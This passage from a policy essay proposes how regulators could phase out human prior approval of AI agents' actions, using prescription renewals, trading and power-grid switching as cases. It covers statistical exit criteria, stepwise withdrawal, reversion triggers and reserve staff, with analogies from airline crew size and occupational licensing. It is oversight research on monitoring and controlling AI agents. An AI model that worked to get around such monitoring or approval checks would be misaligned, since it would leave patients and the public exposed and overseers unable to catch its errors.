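| Comparator | Registered developers | The agent with its physician | Certified operators |
| Margin | 1 percentage point | 0.75 points for atorvastatin, 0.15 for apixaban | 0.1 points |
| Serious error | Illegal trading or an unsafe strategy | A renewal that could cause severe injury | A plan that would cause a blackout |
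| Result needed | No serious errors in 300 cases | No serious errors in 3,400 cases for atorvastatin or 34,000 for apixaban, and all errors within the margin | No serious errors in 3,000 cases |
| Who judges | Developers from outside the firm | Outside physicians with the full health record | Certified operators from another company |
| Stress test | Replays of 50 market shocks | 300 invented patients with missing or conflicting records | 300 simulated faults, including failed alarms |
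| Cap | $2 million of positions per strategy, $10 million in total | 30-day renewals | 5,000 customers per plan, one plan at a time |

At two changes a day, the trading agent would need 150 trading days to reach 300 changes. If 1% of its changes were unsafe, it would make about five unsafe changes a year. The position limits would normally keep the loss from each below $2 million, so the firm could hold enough capital to cover the losses. An agent that sells short can lose more than the value of its position, so the firm would also need an automatic limit on losses. For both the trading and switching agents, meeting the limit on serious errors also satisfies the margin, because an agent that makes serious errors in less than 1% of cases can't be more than one percentage point worse than anyone it is compared with.

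The prescription figures are higher than 3,000 and 30,000 because even good reviewers miss some errors. The outside physicians would have to reject at least 36 of 40 planted errors, and the larger samples allow for them to miss one real error in ten. A company that renews atorvastatin for 100 new patients a day would finish in 34 days, plus follow-up. With ten new apixaban patients a day, it would need more than nine years. Several companies using the same agent could combine their results. Otherwise the physician should keep approving apixaban prescriptions, because the drug is just as risky when a company is too small to collect the evidence quickly.

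If the switching agent writes 20 rerouting plans a day, it would reach 3,000 in 150 days. An error rate of 0.1% would allow about seven local blackouts a year, which operators could repair. The same rate would be unacceptable for plans that put a repair crew on the lines, because an error could kill someone about seven times a year. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 plans, or more than four years, and even that rate would allow a dangerous plan every year or two. A certified operator should keep approving plans that put crews on the lines unless engineers can show that a physical lock outside the agent's control prevents anyone from energising the line.

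## Ending the requirement in steps and restoring it after failures

The model exit clauses end only prior approval. A physician who no longer approves atorvastatin renewals in advance can still watch the agent work and read its decisions afterwards. A regulator can therefore withdraw the rest of the requirement gradually and stop if the results get worse.

### The order of withdrawal

The table applies four steps to the agent that handles 1,000 renewals a day.

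| Step | What physicians do | What must be true first | Physician hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Approve every renewal | The agent has passed tests on invented patients | 50 |
| Supervision | Watch flagged renewals live and read the rest afterwards | The agent has met the exit criterion for that drug, and physicians can cancel an order before the pharmacy fills it | About 56 |
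| Retrospective review of all cases | Read every renewal afterwards | Live watching rarely stops a serious error, and staff can reach patients quickly | 50 |
| Retrospective review of a sample | Read 10% of renewals | Few errors in the full review, good results on planted errors, and a tested way to bring physicians back | 5 |

During supervision, physicians should also read the renewals the software did not flag, because nobody yet knows how many errors it misses. This makes the second step slightly more expensive than the first.

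The regulator should apply these steps to one task at a time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes doing this skill by skill, based on how often humans correct the agent's output. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that developers can already set an agent's autonomy separately for each task and tool, so this approach is feasible.

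*The Digital Apprentice* also has a human authorise each promotion. That person should work for the regulator, because the company gains from each promotion and the physicians who do the reviews may lose work. Advice should come from people with no stake in the decision, as it did in a dispute over airline crews.

### How airliners lost the third crew member

Many airliners once carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots. In August 1980 the FAA certified a new jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, to fly with only two pilots, and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, an agreement with the union averted a walkout and led to a presidential task force. President Reagan gave the task force 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and upcoming jets such as the Boeing 757 and 767.

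The task force's three members included a NASA official and an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) found problems in the statistics on both sides. For example, the FAA had reported fewer accidents per departure with two-person crews, but that advantage disappeared when the task force applied the FAA's own criteria consistently.

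The task force then analysed 230 accidents from 1971 to 1980 and classed 74 as crew-related.

| Crew-related accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| Per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The task force called the overall safety records "statistically indistinguishable", citing more than 19 million two-person departures over 14 years. It concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member.

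Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two-person crews are as safe as three-person crews. The published rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three, so few that the true rate per departure could have been up to about 40% higher with two. The task force also found that the third crew member saw the other aircraft first in 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported and had time to avoid. That is roughly the share expected with three people looking out, and it doesn't show that the pilots would have missed the other aircraft.

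The decision removed one crew member and kept two licensed pilots. The task force also recommended a higher qualification for copilots. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says the union accepted two-person crews only after rigorous testing had proved them safe.

### Why Europe still requires two pilots

Aircraft makers have since proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), using interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody could currently show it to be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

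One reason is that pilots notice a colleague falling ill more reliably than the available sensors do. In one simulation, they took about 90 seconds on average. Another reason is that nobody checks a lone pilot's decisions. In one experiment, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion while the other rested, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned.

This does not show that flying with one pilot at the controls would be dangerous. The researchers couldn't judge the systems meant to replace the second pilot because the manufacturers hadn't given them details. The researchers also had less relevant flight experience to study than the 1981 task force, which could examine years of two-person flights. European rules let one pilot rest at the controls for at most 45 minutes, much less than the proposed two hours or more.

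EASA wants evidence that new cockpit technology is beneficial in normal two-pilot flights before it is used with smaller crews. The agency had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). A regulator of AI agents could likewise test the software that flags doubtful renewals while a physician still approves every order.

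### Why licences rarely end

A requirement can also outlast its purpose. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, found only eight cases in 40 years in which a US state stopped licensing an occupation. In four of them, attempts to bring the licence back soon followed. Alabama dropped its barber licence in 1983 and restored it in 2013.

Later research with much more data supports this. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) traced more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020 in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*. States permanently repealed fewer than 5% of licensing and similar rules, often after the occupation had practically disappeared, as with horseshoers. More than half of the milder rules, such as certification, later became licences.

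Each licence holder has much more at stake than any one customer, so licence holders lobby harder. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against many licensing rules, looked at nearly 500 state reviews of proposed regulations. Occupational associations had started at least 83% of them and consumer advocates 4%. But Carollo and colleagues also found that states license riskier work more often and earlier, so self-interest doesn't fully explain licensing.

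Licensing raises prices, but customers seem to get something in return. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimates that customers' greater willingness to pay offsets 80% of the price increase, but that licensing still reduces the value workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12%. These estimates come from occupations that states license differently, so they are a poor guide to physicians. Willingness to pay is also only an indirect measure of quality.

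Physicians would keep their licences and most of their work if they stopped reviewing an agent's renewals. A new profession of "AI agent operators" would lose its licences and all its work, so it would probably fight much harder to keep the requirement. This is another reason to add the duty to existing licences.

### Expiry dates, reviews and the burden of proof

About 36 US states have passed laws since the 1970s that require periodic reviews of licensing boards and similar bodies, according to Thornton and Timmons, but about half later repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of time, and reviewers rarely recommended ending a licence. When they did, legislatures usually ignored them. Hawaii's auditor recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times, and each time the legislature kept the licence.

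A licensing requirement with an expiry date ends unless legislators vote to keep it. A 2013 Indiana bill would have ended licensing for some 14 occupations this way over five years. A Minnesota bill would have let people challenge a licence in court and shifted the burden of proof to the state, which would have had to show that the licence prevented real harm. Neither bill became law, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

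Until an AI agent meets its exit criterion, the company should have to show that the operator is unnecessary. Once the agent meets it, that step of the requirement should expire after, say, 90 days unless the regulator publishes evidence that the operator still prevents enough harm to justify the cost. A review every two years would also identify criteria that no agent could realistically meet. The company could pay for the review, but the regulator should choose the reviewers.

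### Pressure to end the requirement early

Having physicians read a tenth of renewals instead of all of them saves 45 physician hours a day. At $150 an hour, that is about $2.5 million a year, so a company has good reason to push for the last step before there is enough evidence to support it. There is similar pressure in aviation. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a report that found interest in smaller crews was often economically motivated.

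Politicians may also want to remove many requirements at once. Thornton and Timmons describe several state bills that grouped a dozen or more occupations, with the promise of more jobs. Exempting all "low-risk AI agents" from the operator requirement in one law would similarly skip the question of whether each task was ready to be done without an operator.

A deadline for a decision is useful if the evidence already exists, as it largely did in 1981. If the evidence is missing when the deadline arrives, the operator should stay. The regulator should publish the results for each task, including failed attempts, so that outsiders can see whether it had good reason to relax the rule.

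### When the agent changes during the trial

Legion Health's first two stages in Utah require 1,250 requests in total. A company that handles 30 a day would need 42 days to complete them. If it replaces its agent every four weeks, each version will handle only 840 requests before it is replaced. At 1,000 requests a day, a version could complete both stages in less than two days, although any harm to patients may still take weeks to appear.

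The simplest solution is to keep the same version until the trial ends. Meanwhile, the company can run the new version in the background without letting it send orders. The company also needs a contract that prevents the supplier of the underlying language model from withdrawing the old version during the trial.

Some evidence still applies when a new version of the agent replaces the old one. The harm that a wrong dose of apixaban causes doesn't depend on which model chose it, and a payment limit that the bank enforces still works. Recent figures on physicians' own error rates also remain useful. The agent's previous error rate doesn't automatically apply to the new version, and neither does the share of errors that physicians catch, because the new version's mistakes may be less obvious.

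Replaying old cases can shorten the new trial. Suppose the new version is run on 1,250 stored cases and reaches a different decision in 40. Outside physicians can judge those 40 in two hours, instead of spending more than 60 hours on all 1,250. If none is a new error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.24% on the rate of new errors in such cases. However, the old agent conducted those interviews, so the new version must still be tested on new patients to see whether it asks the right questions. The company also must not have trained the new version on the stored cases.

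| Change | Evidence that carries over | Tests to repeat | Physician's role meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pharmacy address list | All evidence about clinical decisions | Check that orders reach the right pharmacy | Unchanged |
| New guideline for one drug | Results for unaffected drugs | Replay and fresh cases for that drug | Approves renewals of that drug |
| New language model | Harm per error, outside limits, physicians' own error rates | Replay, stress tests and fresh cases for every drug | Approves every renewal the new version makes |

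The regulator should place a change in the last row unless the company shows that it belongs in another. An urgent repair shouldn't wait for a trial, but a physician should approve the repaired agent's orders until the agent passes one.

Aircraft regulators face a similar problem, though it develops more slowly. McLucas and colleagues warned that past accident records alone were not enough to determine the crew size for future aircraft. They expected the FAA to certify each new type separately and urged it to develop procedures for monitoring software changes.

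### Reversion triggers

Suppose the renewal agent has reached the sampling stage. Physicians read 100 renewals a day and recognise seven in ten errors. At the normal error rate of 1%, they find about seven errors in ten days. If the rate doubles, they find about 14. The rule could restore prior approval as soon as they find a set number of errors within ten days.

| Errors that trigger a return | False alarms | Average delay if the error rate doubles | Extra wrong renewals during the delay |
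|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | About 2 a year | 11 days | About 110 |
| 14 | About 1 every 2 years | 17 days | About 170 |
| 16 | About 1 every 11 years | 29 days | About 290 |

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the rate doubles at the start of a period. Fourteen is a reasonable choice for atorvastatin, since a false alarm takes some physician time and most of the extra errors would do little damage. For apixaban, the regulator should accept more false alarms or require a larger sample. Physicians would detect a big failure much faster. If a faulty database made 30% of renewals wrong, they would find about 21 errors on the first day.

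*The Digital Apprentice* uses separate periods to decide on promotion but allows overlapping ones for monitoring. This is sensible because overlapping periods reveal problems sooner, but in promotion decisions they would count the same good results more than once. Overlapping periods also give more chances for a false alarm, so the limits in the table would need adjusting.

The count of errors physicians find can look reassuring even when they are paying less attention. If the agent's error rate doubles while the share of errors physicians catch falls from 70% to 35%, they still find seven errors every ten days. A second trigger should therefore apply when physicians miss too many planted errors.

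Severe errors need a separate trigger. A single prescription renewal that could have killed a patient should restore prior approval for that drug until somebody finds the cause. Other drugs can stay at the lighter step if the cause clearly doesn't affect them. After a return to prior approval, the company should have to correct the fault and pass the relevant tests again with new cases.

### Keeping licensed people available

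One physician can do the day's reviews at the sampling stage, but prior approval of 1,000 renewals takes seven physicians. A trigger that restores prior approval is therefore of little use if the company can't find six more physicians the next morning. Until they arrive, the agent should send only the renewals that one physician can approve, about 160 a day, starting with patients who are about to run out of medicine.

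A reserve costs little compared with the savings. Twelve physicians who each work one eight-hour shift a month at $150 an hour would cost $14,400 a month, about what the company saves in two days by sampling. They would also need a retainer for being on call. During their paid shifts, they should handle some renewals without the agent to keep up their skills, and practise on cases with planted errors.

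People who return also need time to understand the situation. Rutten and colleagues report that a pilot's thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking, and that crews in their simulator had trouble working together again. Physicians on call may be awake but won't know what the agent has been doing. The company should give them a short briefing on the fault, the affected drugs and the patients who may already have the wrong medicine. It should also rehearse the return at least once a year.

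Restoring a licence after a whole workforce has gone without one takes much longer. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in the early 1980s, and state reviewers repeatedly advised against restoring the licence. The state has required funeral homes to hold a business licence since 2009, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). CPR News' *Several funeral industry regulation bills signed into law* (2024) reports that the state gained the power to inspect funeral homes in 2022 but assigned no full-time inspector.

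In 2023, investigators found about 190 bodies at one funeral home, whose owners had given some families fake ashes. The legislature voted the next year to restore individual licences, but the requirement does not take effect until January 2027. Many people in the trade had no degree in it, so the state had to offer provisional licences to experienced workers who pass an exam. Inspectors might well have prevented more of the abuse than a degree requirement would have.

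If states had to rebuild a profession of AI agent operators in the same way, the agents would have to stop or work unsupervised for years. The regulator should therefore keep the exam and training open after it relaxes the rule, and count how many qualified people could return within a week. If there are too few to handle the essential cases, it shouldn't relax the rule further.
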